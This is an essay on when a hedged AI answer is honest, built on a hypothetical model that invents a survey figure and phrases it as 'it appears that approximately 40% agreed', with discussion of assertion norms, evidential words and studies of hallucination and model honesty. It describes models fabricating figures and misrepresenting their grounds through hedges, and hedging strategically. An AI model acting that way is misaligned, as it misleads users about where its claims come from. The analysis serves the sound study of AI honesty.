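# When a Hedged AI Answer Is Honest and When It Disguises a Fabrication

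## The question and a worked case

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a statement, such as "I think", "apparently" or "about". People hedge when they are unsure, being polite, or protecting themselves from blame. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, hedge too. They also make up dates, quotations and percentages, and present them in the same fluent prose as everything else they write. Sometimes they hedge a figure they have made up. The hedge might fairly warn the reader that the figure is unreliable, or it might just make the figure sound like the work of a careful writer.

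Take a small local survey about some proposal. A user asks a model what share of respondents agreed. The model has no search tool, and its training data contained nothing about the survey. It answers: "it appears that approximately 40% agreed". This is the survey case, and the model could have replied in other ways:

- "40% agreed."
- "I don't know."
- "I have no data on this survey; my guess is 40%."
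- "Similar surveys often find 30 to 50%."

The original answer, the bare figure and the open guess all contain the number 40, but they lead the user to different conclusions about where it came from. A user who reads "40% agreed" will assume that the model has seen the result, while one who reads "my guess is 40%" knows to look it up. The reply about similar surveys makes a claim about a whole class of surveys instead of this one, and the model needs grounds for that claim too. If the model made up "30 to 50%", the reply still contains a fabrication.

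### Honesty, accuracy and fabrication

Honesty here means not misrepresenting either the world or one's own grounds. A speaker misrepresents the world by presenting as true something she believes is false. She misrepresents her grounds by giving a wrong idea of what her statement is based on, for instance by sounding as if she had read a report she never saw. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its model Claude should behave, covers both. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. The document also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or misleading implication. This rule matters for the survey case because someone defending "it appears" could always reply that the model never quite committed itself to anything.

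The phrase "more or less confidence" covers understating confidence as well as overstating it. Anthropic counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or to placate people, as a breach of honesty. So saying "I don't know" is not automatically honest. It is true of this particular survey, but "I have no idea" might be false if the model has a decent sense of how such votes usually go.

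Accuracy is a separate matter and depends only on whether the statement fits the facts. If the organisers count the forms and find that exactly 40% agreed, the bare figure is accurate, but the model has still misrepresented its grounds, because it had none and was right by luck. If 71% agreed, the answer "I have no data on this survey; my guess is 40%" is off by 31 points but still honest.

Honesty is easy to confuse with accuracy. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as a model's capacity to state both what it believes and what is factually accurate, which leaves no room for an honest mistake. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. That ranking is a sensible measure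 of how well things turned out for the user, but it would give odd results as a test of honesty. The survey answer would come second or fourth depending on how the respondents had voted, although the model did the same thing either way.

Measurements also suggest that a model can be accurate without being honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models will state what they believe to be false when pressured to. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power got more facts right but were, if anything, less honest (a rank correlation of about −0.6). In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for use by the Dutch government, GPT-5 had the best factuality score, 0.76, and the worst honesty score, 0.14. Across all the models in that evaluation, however, the two scores had a weak positive correlation.

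The survey case is a different failure from the one that MASK provokes, however. Nobody is pushing the model towards 40%, and it is not hiding some other figure that it takes to be the true one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates dishonesty, which is stating something "believed" to be false, from incompetence, which is stating a falsehood that the system assesses as true. The survey answer fits neither very well, because the model may never have assessed the matter at all. The same document concedes that where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true, honesty has no workable definition. This is a good reason to keep grounds in the definition alongside belief. Nobody has to read a model's beliefs to establish that it had no search tool and no record of the survey. (With a real model the search tool is easy to check and the training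 data much harder. The survey case settles both by stipulation.)

Fabrication means presenting invented content as if one had found, remembered or measured it. This definition does not depend on motive. Human fabricators usually intend to deceive, but a model can fabricate without that intent. Partly for this reason, *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) treats AI hallucinations, which it describes as plausible outputs with fabricated or inaccurate content, as a distinct kind of misinformation. Whether invented content counts as fabrication depends largely on how it is presented. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants fake government statistics for a satirical article. The model may supply them without lying, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. Inventing a number is therefore harmless in itself. "My guess is 40%" is not a fabrication even if the model has just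 invented the number, but the same number stated as "40% agreed" is. It is harder to decide whether "it appears that approximately 40% agreed" belongs with the guess or with the bare figure.

### What "no evidence" can mean

A language model writes by estimating the probability of what comes next from the text so far, then picking from the likely continuations. Once it has begun answering a question about a percentage with "it appears that approximately", nearly every likely continuation is a number, so it produces one. What the model has learned affects which number it produces. It may have learned a lot about the subject or nothing, and the phrase "no evidence" covers at least three different situations.

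In the mildest of them, the model has no information about this survey but does have a usable base rate, which is how common something is in a wider class. Suppose the proposal is a new cycle lane, and the training data included hundreds of reports on cycle lane consultations. Figures near 40% may then be likely continuations because such consultations often come out near 40%, which is a real though indirect reason to give that figure.

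*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models make such estimates. Its 178 statistics came from filtering large public datasets by randomly chosen conditions, so they probably appear nowhere in training data. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models gave a probability distribution for each statistic, and their estimates were about as accurate as ones based on five samples from the real population. Accuracy varied by subject. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a five-item sample on 74% of the health statistics but only 37% of the salary statistics. Throughout, a model's confidence was only weakly related to its accuracy.

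Newer models may well do better. But if "five samples" is roughly right for the survey case, the model's base rate is about as precise as a poll of five random people. In a town where 40% agree, such a poll has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. A base rate that imprecise still suggests that near-unanimous support would be surprising, but it doesn't justify "approximately 40%" as a pollster would use the phrase. Even "30 to 50%" is too narrow if the user takes it as a forecast for this survey.

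Sometimes a model has no information that bears on the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. The model had learned what a birthday looks like, but no pattern connects people's names to their birthdays, so a model that has not memorised the date can only pick a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors from this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate text.

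A survey percentage is never quite as arbitrary as a birthday. Even if the user calls the proposal only "option C", the share lies between 0 and 100 and probably not at either end, so the boundary with the base-rate situation is blurry. MD5 hashes, 32-character codes that a computer calculates from a piece of text, are a pure example of an arbitrary answer. Without the calculation or a memory of the result, no candidate is better than any other. OpenAI treats "I believe it's" followed by a wrong hash as a violation, and the same wrong hash without "I believe" as a worse one.

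Models sometimes decline to answer, but whether they do can have little to do with whether they have the answer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) describes an internal signal in Google's Gemma-4 that tracks how familiar a name is. Artificially strengthening the signal reduced refusals to zero for obscure and even invented names. Weakening it far enough made the model refuse on every well-known name. If something similar holds in other models, a model could give a figure when asked about a survey in a famous city but answer "I don't know" to the same question about a village, even if it has no more evidence about the city.

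Material that only looks like evidence can have a similar effect. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested 12 models on decisions about 24 market events. The models committed to a decision 24.5% of the time with no panel of market data, 37.6% with real data, and 36.8% with a panel in which every figure came from a different date. They could hardly have detected the swap, because the substituted figures were consistent with each other, but the irrelevant data still made them more willing to answer. Similarly, a user who pastes in the survey's questionnaire and a table of respondents' ages might get a more definite percentage from a model that has no more information about the result.

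The worst situation is when the model has evidence against its answer. For example, a user might mention that most respondents backed the proposal, then ask for the share, and the model might still answer 40%. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found failures of this sort in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist it was. When the test offered only the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight model set-ups. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Everyday questions also caused errors. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

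Hu and colleagues attribute the wrong answer to frequency in the training data, where short distances go with walking far more often than car washes go with anything. In their mathematical model, the odds of the wrong answer rise with that imbalance. The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two associations, which they expect to hold mainly where the two rarely appeared together in training. Their questions also forced a choice between two options, so applying the result to an open-ended percentage is an extrapolation. But if reports on local consultations mostly describe lukewarm support, a model can give a lukewarm number for the same reason, despite what the user has just written.

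Any of these situations can produce the same sentence, "it appears that approximately 40% agreed." The user can't tell from it whether the figure is a rough estimate, a random pick, or something her own message contradicts.

### Four kinds of hedge

In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) describe a hedge as weakening the speaker's commitment to an asserted proposition, that is, one presented as true, normally with a plain declarative sentence. "Jane left the party" commits the speaker to Jane's having left, and "Jane left the party, I think" commits her to less. They distinguish hedges that report a weak attitude from hedges that point to a weak source of evidence, and they put "perhaps" and "might" in the evidential group. For the survey case, it is better to separate those two from words like "reportedly", which implies that a report exists. They also set aside words that make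 the content itself less precise, such as "approximately". That word is half of the hedging in the survey answer, so the definition of a hedge has to be broad enough to include it.

| Kind of hedge | Example | The survey answer with only this hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude words | "I think" | "I think 40% agreed." |
| Evidential words | "it appears" | "It appears that 40% agreed." |
| Possibility and probability words | "perhaps" | "Perhaps 40% agreed." |
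| Approximators | "approximately" | "Approximately 40% agreed." |

The simple argument that hedging is enough only protects a speaker whose hedge matches her actual position. Benton and van Elswyk remark that a speaker does nothing wrong by standing to a proposition in the way she says she does, so someone who says she is guessing, and is guessing, has misled nobody. Van Elswyk's positional norm makes this a rule by permitting a declarative only to a speaker in the epistemic position it signals (knowing, believing, having evidence, guessing). But a model can produce a hedge as easily as it can produce a percentage. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a test built on coding requests that no program could fulfil, classed 19% of the hallucinated responses as "hedged compliance", in which the model signals that something is wrong and then goes ahead anyway.

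The question is which of these hedges, if any, makes the survey answer honest. That may depend on which of the three situations the model is in, because a word that fairly describes a guess from a base rate may be wrong for a number with no basis. Neither hedge the model chose makes clear that the number could be a guess, since "it appears" suggests evidence and "approximately" suggests a rounded figure.

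## What a plain statement claims and how a hedge changes it

The sentence "40% agreed" mentions respondents and a share but not the writer, yet the user assumes the writer has seen the result. Knowing where that assumption comes from helps explain how "I think" or "it appears" affects it.

### The knowledge norm

One widely held answer is that people who make a plain statement present themselves as knowing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* traces the idea to G. E. Moore and Max Black, and then to Peter Unger, who backed it in 1975 with patterns from ordinary conversation. Timothy Williamson later turned it into a rule, the knowledge norm:

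> One must: assert that p only if one knows that p.

Here p is any proposition. Williamson treats the rule as part of what assertion is, much as the rules of chess are part of chess. On his view, asserting something without knowing it is like giving an order without the authority to give it.

The best-known evidence for the knowledge norm comes from Moore. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" could easily be true, since dogs bark whether or not the speaker knows it, but nobody can sensibly say it. Philosophers call such sentences Moorean, and the knowledge norm explains why they sound absurd, because the speaker presents herself as knowing that dogs bark and then denies knowing it. "40% agreed, but I don't know what share agreed" is absurd for the same reason. A model can produce the same conflict across two replies if it gives the figure and then, when the user asks how it knows, says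 it has no data on the survey.

Unger's evidence comes from how listeners challenge plain statements. They can nearly always ask "How do you know?", and the speaker can't avoid the question by saying she never claimed to know. If she replies "well, I think so", everyone takes her to have weakened her claim. Similarly, when somebody asks whether John is in his office, "I don't know" is a good reply, even though the question was about John, not anyone's knowledge.

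A ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly lose, but many people find it improper to say "your ticket will lose" before the draw. High probability doesn't seem to be enough for a flat statement. The survey figure is far less probable than a losing ticket, even in the mildest situation, where the model has a usable base rate. Suppose the base rate is as informative as a poll of five people, two of whom agreed. If every share was equally likely before the poll, the chance that the true share rounds to 40% is about 2%.

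All these patterns reverse once the speaker hedges. "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds fine, but "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" sounds strange. Benton and van Elswyk conclude that knowledge is the standard people hedge against. In *Hedging in discourse*, van Elswyk adds that "How do you know?" is a natural reply to "The monstera wilted" but an odd one to "The monstera wilted, I think". He also notes that "I know the monstera wilted" is no weaker than the bare sentence, as expected if the bare sentence already signals knowledge.

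### Rival norms and the bare figure

Many philosophers find the knowledge norm too strict. A speaker with excellent evidence who turns out to be unluckily wrong doesn't seem to have done anything improper. Defenders of the norm reply that she broke the rule but has a good excuse, and critics object that this multiplies the senses in which a statement can be proper. The main rivals set the requirement elsewhere:

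| Norm | One must assert p only if | When it allows "40% agreed" |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (Williamson) | one knows that p | Never in the survey case |
| Truth (Weiner) | p is true | If 40% happens to be right |
| Reasonable to believe (Lackey) | it is reasonable for one to believe p | Only with a far more precise base rate |
| Supportive reasons (McKinnon) | one has supportive reasons for p, the relevant conventional and pragmatic elements of the context are present, and one asserts p at least partly because of this | Perhaps with a rough base rate, in an undemanding setting |
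| Context-shifting (Goldberg) | one satisfies epistemic condition E with respect to p, where E varies with the context | If both sides understand that the figure is a guess |

A model that states the right figure by chance has technically obeyed the truth norm. But anyone who must say only true things should have evidence before speaking, so the norm indirectly creates a duty to check, which the model has ignored.

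Jennifer Lackey's norm doesn't require the speaker to believe what she asserts. Lackey designed it for "selfless" assertions, in which a speaker has excellent evidence for p and appreciates it, fails to believe p for some unrelated reason, and asserts p anyway. The norm could therefore apply to language models without anyone having to settle whether they believe anything. But it still requires grounds, and it isn't reasonable to believe a figure that has a 2% chance of being right. The same thin evidence does support looser claims. With two out of five in favour, the chance that fewer than 90% of the town agreed is above 99%, so "fewer than 90% agreed" would probably satisfy Lackey's norm, though not necessarily Williamson's.

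McKinnon's norm is the most permissive of these. A rough base rate is a supportive reason of sorts, and it might be enough in a pub quiz. But a model with no information at all fails the first clause, which requires supportive reasons. Benton and van Elswyk complain that the clause about context is obscure. McKinnon's own examples seem to let practical factors allow a speaker to assert p even when the speaker's reasons favour the opposite, which would contradict the first clause.

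Sanford Goldberg's condition E depends on what all parties could reasonably take to be their mutual beliefs, including beliefs about what the participants need to know and how good the available information is likely to be. The default standard is plausibly knowledge. A survey has an exact result that somebody can count, and the user presumably wants that result, so the default should hold. The standard would drop if she had asked for any number to fill a gap in a mock-up. It might also drop if a chat service printed a notice under every answer saying that the figures may be guesses, provided that users took it in, since a notice that most users ignore doesn't create a mutual belief. The bare figure would then be permissible, but only because nobody would learn much from it any more.

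Some philosophers doubt that assertion has its own norm and prefer to rely on Paul Grice's general rules for cooperative conversation. Stating the figure breaks those rules too, because one of them is "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence."

So the choice of norm makes little difference to the bare answer. The answer is acceptable if the model happens to be right, if the setting makes almost any reason good enough, or if the user already takes the number for a guess. These philosophers mainly disagree about speakers who have good evidence but fall just short of knowledge, and the model in the survey case isn't such a speaker.

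### What changes when the speaker hedges

In Benton and van Elswyk's account, a plain statement represents the speaker as knowing, and a hedge represents her as being in a weaker position, such as believing or guessing. They connect this to blame through what they call the responsibility–position link, on which a speaker is responsible for less when she represents herself as being in a weaker position. If she states flatly that Jane left the party, she has to be able to back up a claim to knowledge, but if she adds "I think", she only has to back up a belief. They don't specify exactly how responsibility varies with position, but they think any good theory of assertion must accommodate the link. This is a problem for theories that define assertion purely as a commitment to defend what is asserted. On those theories, the speaker's epistemic position is a side effect, so a hedge could change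 it and leave the commitment as strong as before.

The same words can hedge in one conversation and not in another. "I think 40% agreed" is a hedged answer about the survey if the user asks what share agreed, but a plain answer about the model's opinion if she asks what the model thinks the share was. In Van Elswyk's tests, "I don't know, but I think the monstera wilted" is fine as an answer to "Which plant wilted?" but absurd as an answer to "Do you think the monstera wilted?" So a user who asks for the model's opinion gets an unhedged report about the model itself, and the model needs grounds for that report too.

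A speaker can also hedge by reporting what someone else thinks. "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted" is a weak answer to the question about plants, although it doesn't directly express the speaker's own view. In the survey case, "the organisers think 40% agreed" would be an equally weak claim about the result, but it would also attribute an invented opinion to the organisers without any hedge.

Some cautious-sounding phrases aren't hedges in this sense. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk gives "Don't hold me to this, but" and "This is off the record" as examples. A speaker uses them to limit the damage to herself if things go wrong, but she still signals that she knows what she is asserting. The standard advice to "check official sources" looks similar, because a person can know a figure and still recommend checking it. If a model adds that advice to "40% agreed", the user is warned to be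 careful but has no reason to think that the model never saw the result.

### Whether a hedged statement is an assertion

A speaker can properly say "Jane, I guess, left the party" without knowing that she left, but the knowledge norm would forbid the statement if it were an assertion. The traditional solution is to class it as a guess or a conjecture, to which the knowledge norm doesn't apply. Asserting, guessing, conjecturing and predicting are then related acts, each with its own epistemic position. McKinnon instead counts them all as assertions of different strengths, under one loose norm. Benton and van Elswyk object that if hedged and plain statements must meet the same requirement, it is unclear what the speaker gains by hedging.

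Goldberg suggested to them that someone who hedges where the context calls for more may be making an assertion "by courtesy": she can't offer information of the required quality, but she cooperates as best she can, and the others give her credit for it. They reply that a person who announces he is breaking a rule is being very cooperative, but he is still breaking it. They leave the wider question open. The traditional solution might need as many kinds of act as there are epistemic positions, and statements with "I think" inserted in them behave like assertions in some respects.

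Flagging uncertainty counts for a lot in defence of a hedged survey answer, because honesty, as defined earlier, is a duty not to misrepresent the world or one's grounds. Benton and van Elswyk's reply to Goldberg seems to undermine this common defence, since admitting ignorance would not excuse a model whose duty was to know. But they also note that a speaker who admits to falling short contributes information without misrepresenting her position. So "I have no data on this survey; my guess is 40%" can be a perfectly good guess rather than a bad assertion.

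### The positional norm

Van Elswyk offers a rule that covers plain and hedged statements alike, whether or not the hedged ones are assertions:

A speaker must not make a statement, plain or hedged, unless they are in the epistemic position that it signals in its context.

What the rule requires depends on the sentence the speaker chooses:

| Statement | Position signalled | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
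| p | p is known | One must know p |
| p, I think | p is thought | One must think p |
| I guess that p | p is guessed | One must guess p |
| Probably p | p is probable | One must have p be probable |
| It is possible that p | p is possible | One must have p be possible |

For a plain statement, this is the knowledge norm again. A speaker can also be at fault under the other lines. A model with only the five-person base rate can't say "probably 40% agreed", because 40% is improbable on its evidence. It can say that 40% is possible. It can also say that it guesses 40%, if the way it arrived at the number counts as guessing.

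The norm forbids two kinds of misrepresentation. A speaker over-represents when she signals a stronger position than she has, for example by stating a guess plainly. She anti-represents when her position favours the opposite of what she says. Someone who believes that Jane stayed anti-represents whether she says "Jane left" or "Jane left, I think". Van Elswyk points out that the leading definitions of lying all involve anti-representation.

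A user might mention that most respondents backed the proposal, and the model might still answer "I think 40% agreed". If the model registered her remark, this looks like anti-representation, and the hedge doesn't fix that. If the remark had no effect on the answer, it is closer to incompetence. Van Elswyk distinguishes incompetence from the weakness of a speaker's position. Two people may both be guessing, one sensibly and one against what she knows, and "I guess" is true of both. An honest hedge therefore doesn't tell the hearer how good the guesser is. In the OpenEstimate tests described earlier, o4-mini did far better on health statistics than on salaries, but "my guess is" would have been equally fair for both.

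### What the hearer gets

Van Elswyk also asks what function hedging has, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. He is looking for the benefit that explains why people keep hedging, and he argues that speaker and hearer must both share in it, or one of them would stop cooperating. This rules out protecting the speaker's reputation or reducing her liability as the only function, because the hearer would gain nothing from such hedges and would have good reason to suspect that the speaker was evading something.

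His own proposal is that hedges warn the hearer of positional risk, his term for the risk of relying on someone whose position is weak. Without hedges, a speaker who doesn't know could only keep quiet or make a plain statement and deceive people. A hedge lets her share what information she has while warning the hearer how far to trust it. In the survey case, a bare "I don't know" leaves out whatever base rate the model has, and a plain "40% agreed" misleads. An answer openly given as a guess avoids both problems.

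The warning works only if speakers usually mean it. Anybody can say "I think", whereas a red deer stag can't easily fake a loud roar, because the volume depends on his size. Van Elswyk argues that social norms keep the words reliable. People come to value following the norm for its own sake, others criticise them when they break it, and a bad reputation harms them later.

Given that reliability, he says, a hearer is entitled to take a position no stronger than the one the speaker signalled. She may believe p on hearing "p, I believe", but not on hearing "it is possible that p". Other evidence can override this default. Someone who knows that a friend says "probably" even about things he is sure of can reasonably conclude more.

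A similar limit applies when she passes the information on. If somebody challenges her, she can refer them to the original speaker, but only to defend a position as strong as the one he signalled. So if the model replies "my guess is 40%" and the user writes "40% agreed" in a report, she has to defend the figure herself. If the model replies "it appears that 40% agreed" and she writes the same thing, she is entitled to send critics to the model for the evidence, though in the survey case it has none.

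### Why some requirement always remains

To combine these rules, we can rank epistemic positions by strength and write *a* for the position the speaker has, *e* for the one her sentence signals, and *h* for the strongest one the hearer may take up on her word alone. The positional norm requires *a* ≥ *e*, and the limit on the hearer is *h* ≤ *e*. If the speaker follows the norm, then *h* ≤ *a*, so her word alone never entitles the hearer to a stronger position than she has.

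A hedge lowers *e*, so the speaker needs less to make the statement honestly. She still needs something, because the hedge signals some other position in place of knowledge, and she has to be in that position. She can lower *e* almost to nothing by saying "it is possible that 40% agreed", but that lowers *h* too. The user may then conclude only that 40% isn't ruled out, which the user probably knew already. A speaker can't honestly give the hearer a usable figure if she meets only a requirement that anyone could meet.

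A hedged statement can still be an overstatement, because *e* can be well below knowledge and still be above *a*. If the model has nothing on the survey, "it appears that 40% agreed" claims less than "40% agreed" but still more than the model has a basis for. The simple defence of hedged fabrications overlooks this because it assumes that hedging is safe, and that the more a model hedges, the less it can be overstating.

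The single ranking is a simplification. Somebody who knows p also thinks p, so she can truthfully say "I think". But if she knows the result only because she counted the forms herself, and hasn't heard it from anyone, "I heard that 40% agreed" is false. Van Elswyk notes that "I heard" doesn't even imply belief. Hedges of that sort require a particular source as well as, or instead of, a certain strength, so a speaker in a stronger position still can't use them truthfully without that source.

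### Hedging too much

The positional norm permits under-representation, in which *e* is lower than *a*. A speaker who knows p and says "p, I think" is in the position she signals, because knowing includes thinking. This allows what van Elswyk calls strategic hedging, where the speaker hedges for her own benefit and the hearer would be better off if she didn't. She may expect hostile questions and want less to defend, or she may want to protect her reputation. She may also hedge to be polite, for instance when someone who bristles at liberal opinions asks her about politics.

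Strategic hedging is cheap, because other people can hardly ever prove it. Challenged, the speaker can reply that she really was unsure and wanted to be open about it. The hearer pays for it, since *h* can't exceed *e*, and she is left with a weaker entitlement than the speaker could have given her. (Van Elswyk makes an exception for people who hedge because they would otherwise face discrimination. There the speaker pays as well.)

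He concedes that under-representing can still mislead. Someone who says "I think" normally suggests that she doesn't know, just as "I ate some of the pizza" suggests that she didn't eat all of it. If misleading people this way is wrong, some other norm has to explain why. Anthropic's rule for Claude, which forbids conveying either less or more confidence than the model has, would do so. A model could fully satisfy the positional norm while adding "perhaps" to every claim it could have stated plainly, so the norm is weaker than the standard of honesty that at least one developer has set.

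Users can easily mistake the survey answer for this sort of excessive caution because the wording is the same. A user who reads "it appears that approximately 40% agreed" may well suppose that the model has seen the result and is being careful. The user would be right to trust the figure if it came from an over-cautious expert, but badly wrong if the model had made it up.

### Whether models assert at all

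Everything so far assumes a speaker who can follow or break a norm, and several philosophers deny that a language model is one. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, require that the system's outputs have a descriptive function and that the agents it deals with be able to sanction it. They argue that models trained only to imitate text fail the first condition, and that models trained further for correctness, or for sticking to their sources, may meet it but can't be sanctioned. Users do rate answers down and developers do train on the ratings, which adjusts the system, but it is much less clear that this holds anybody to account. Van Elswyk's explanation of why hedges are reliable also relies on criticism and reputation, so if Butlin and Viebahn are right, part of what makes a human "I think" trustworthy is missing from a model's.

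They also consider proxy assertions, which an AI system generates on behalf of a human agent. Suppose the town council puts a chatbot on its website and adopts its answers as the council's own. "40% agreed" might then be the council's assertion, and the council would have to know that the figure is true.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also argues, from moral psychology, that present-day models can't assert. Cooperative speakers have "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what their partner wants from the conversation and act on it. In a joint project, anyone shown this respect owes it in return, because a partner who doesn't return it is free-riding. If models had it, we would owe it to them. But we owe a model nothing when we close the browser tab while it is still answering, whereas we would owe a friend an apology for walking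 off mid-sentence. Almotahari concludes that models lack discursive respect and so can't be cooperative speakers. Without cooperation, they can't pass on knowledge in the way successful human assertions do, and asserting requires that ability.

The step about the debt is doubtful. A model might be reliably disposed to get things right for the user and yet be owed nothing, because it can't be hurt. Almotahari would answer that such a disposition isn't discursive respect, since creating the debt is part of what respect is. That answer protects the argument but makes the conclusion narrower than it sounds. Almotahari uses "assertion" as a technical term for one way of transmitting knowledge, and allows that models may transmit it in another way, comparable to animal signals. An answer about a survey can also inform or misinform its reader in that way.

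In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) proposes a rule meant to hold whether or not models can assert. It covers high-stakes matters, where outputs can affect things like public debate, legal status, health or liberty. On these matters, a system should affirm or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate, a record of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined". In Jülich's example, a citizen asks whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. The certificate would show the evidence and the standard applied, such as a $500,000 threshold for serious corruption, so the citizen could accept the evidence and still dispute the threshold.

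Machines are held to a stricter standard than people because journalists and experts can be made to answer for their mistakes afterwards, while there may be nobody clearly answerable for a machine's mistakes. The grounds for a machine's claim therefore have to be available when it makes the claim. The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a claim that something exists needs a construction of it. Jülich also shows that a system must be able to answer "Undetermined". A system that gave a certified yes or no in every case would amount to a procedure for deciding every case, and no such procedure is available for many public questions.

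Jülich holds that a hedged answer does not meet the requirement if it still functions as a verdict. If the town's survey counted as high-stakes, "it appears that approximately 40% agreed" would need the same certificate as "40% agreed", which in practice means a count of the forms. This is stricter than the positional norm. Van Elswyk argued for hedging on the grounds that people who don't know can still be useful, and a rule that replaces a weak but honest indication with "Undetermined" loses some of that usefulness. The loss seems acceptable for a verdict on corruption, but it's harder to say whether it is for a question about a cycle lane.

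*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether models have picked up the norms of assertion. Twelve models judged whether a character called Robin made sense in saying Moorean sentences of the form "p, but I don't believe that", which is the belief version of the paradox, not the knowledge version. Overall, they placed these sentences between coherent ones and outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference, but acceptance rose sharply when Robin was only reading p aloud from a worksheet and so wasn't asserting it. The average increase was 53 percentage points for models that reasoned first and 40 for those that didn't.

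A further test casts doubt on whether the models grasp what assertion requires. Zheng and colleagues asked them what Robin would say in various states of mind, and separately what state she must be in if she says a given sentence. The two sets of answers were often inconsistent, and reasoning made the inconsistency worse. Where Robin had evidence that p but believed the opposite, most models judged that she wouldn't utter the Moorean sentence, then accepted that same state of mind as an explanation when she did. Some models mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning in more than 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. Written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reaches its answer, and larger commercial models may do better. But the models were judging Robin's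 statements, and a model that can explain what is wrong with "40% agreed, but I don't believe that" may still state an invented 40% itself.

Whether models can assert matters less to the user than one might expect. If they can, a model that states an invented figure breaks the norm and misleads her in the ordinary way. If they can't, there may be no norm to break, but she is still reading the kind of English sentence that has signalled knowledge in nearly every conversation she has had. Van Elswyk lists several explanations of that signal. On some of them, it belongs to the grammar or meaning of the sentence, so it would be there whatever produced the words. On others, it depends on a speaker who is bound by a norm, so a model's sentence would carry no real signal but would look the same on the screen.

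She may even be worse off if models can't assert. On van Elswyk's account, she is entitled to rely on a statement because norms keep speakers honest about their positions. If those norms don't apply, she loses the entitlement without noticing, unless something else, such as a good record of accuracy, replaces it. The same is true of hedged answers. When people say "it appears", they usually have some basis for it, and she will assume that the model does too.

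## "Appears", "seems" and "apparently": hedges that claim evidence

People who say "it appears" usually have some evidence, such as a chart, a half-heard announcement or the look on someone's face. Linguists use the term evidentiality for the marking of a speaker's source of information. English speakers can leave their source out. *A Modular Approach to Evidentiality* (Asudeh and Toivonen, 2017) cites a figure from the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald that in about a quarter of the world's languages, the grammar requires a source in every statement. In Tariana, a language of the northwest Amazon, a speaker who reports that a dog bit a man has to mark her source with a verb ending, so if she made up the bite, she would have to make up a source too. The ending is *-ka* if she saw it happen, *-mahka* if she heard it happen, *-sika* if she infers it (from a scar, say) and *-pidaka* if someone told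 her.

English speakers do the same job with optional verbs and adverbs, and one word can serve for several kinds of source:

| Use | What the speaker goes on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Something she sees, hears or smells | "The hall appears to be empty," from the doorway |
| Inferential | Signs or facts from which she draws a conclusion | "They've apparently finished counting," on seeing the lights go out |
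| Hearsay | Somebody's report | "Apparently 40% agreed," after a call from an organiser |

"Reportedly" has only the hearsay use. Carretero, Marín-Arrese and Lavid-López (2017), in *Adverbs as evidentials*, examined 100 examples of "apparently" from American broadcasts and newspapers and found that hearsay uses were more common than inferential ones. In the survey case, "it appears" might suggest that the model saw a bar chart, worked the figure out from a partial count, or read a news story. The user can't tell which of these the phrase implies, and the model did none of them.

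The evidence also has to be the speaker's own. In *On the Interpretation of English Sentential Adverbials in Interrogatives*, Lim (2013) describes how adverbs like "apparently" and "reportedly" take the speaker's perspective in statements and the addressee's in questions. So a speaker can't defend "apparently 40% agreed" by saying that the organisers must have the forms somewhere.

These words weaken a claim. Asudeh and Toivonen point out that "It looked to Sara like Margaret laughed" leaves room for "but she didn't", whereas "Sara saw Margaret laugh" doesn't. They also asked 69 English speakers to assume that one sentence was true and rate the likelihood of another, from 1 ("I have no idea") to 5 ("It is true"). People who read that Ron saw the kids playing rated the likelihood that the kids had played at 4.59 on average. For people who read that it looked like the kids were playing, the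 average was 3.59, so they still treated the hedged sentence as much better than no information.

### Seeing Tom and seeing his kitchen

Rudolph's *Acquaintance and Evidence in Appearance Language* explains what evidence a speaker needs to use such words. Suppose Ann walks into Tom's kitchen. Tom isn't there, but pots are bubbling on the stove and ingredients are on the counter. Ann can say "It looks like Tom is cooking". She can't properly say "Tom looks like he's cooking", because that would imply that she has seen Tom.

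Rudolph calls these implications acquaintance inferences. Both sentences imply that Ann has perceived evidence that Tom is cooking, and "Tom looks like he's cooking" also implies that she has perceived Tom himself. The plain sentence "Tom is cooking" implies neither, since Ann could say it if Ben had phoned and told her. It makes a stronger claim about Tom than the hedged sentences do, but implies less about Ann's source.

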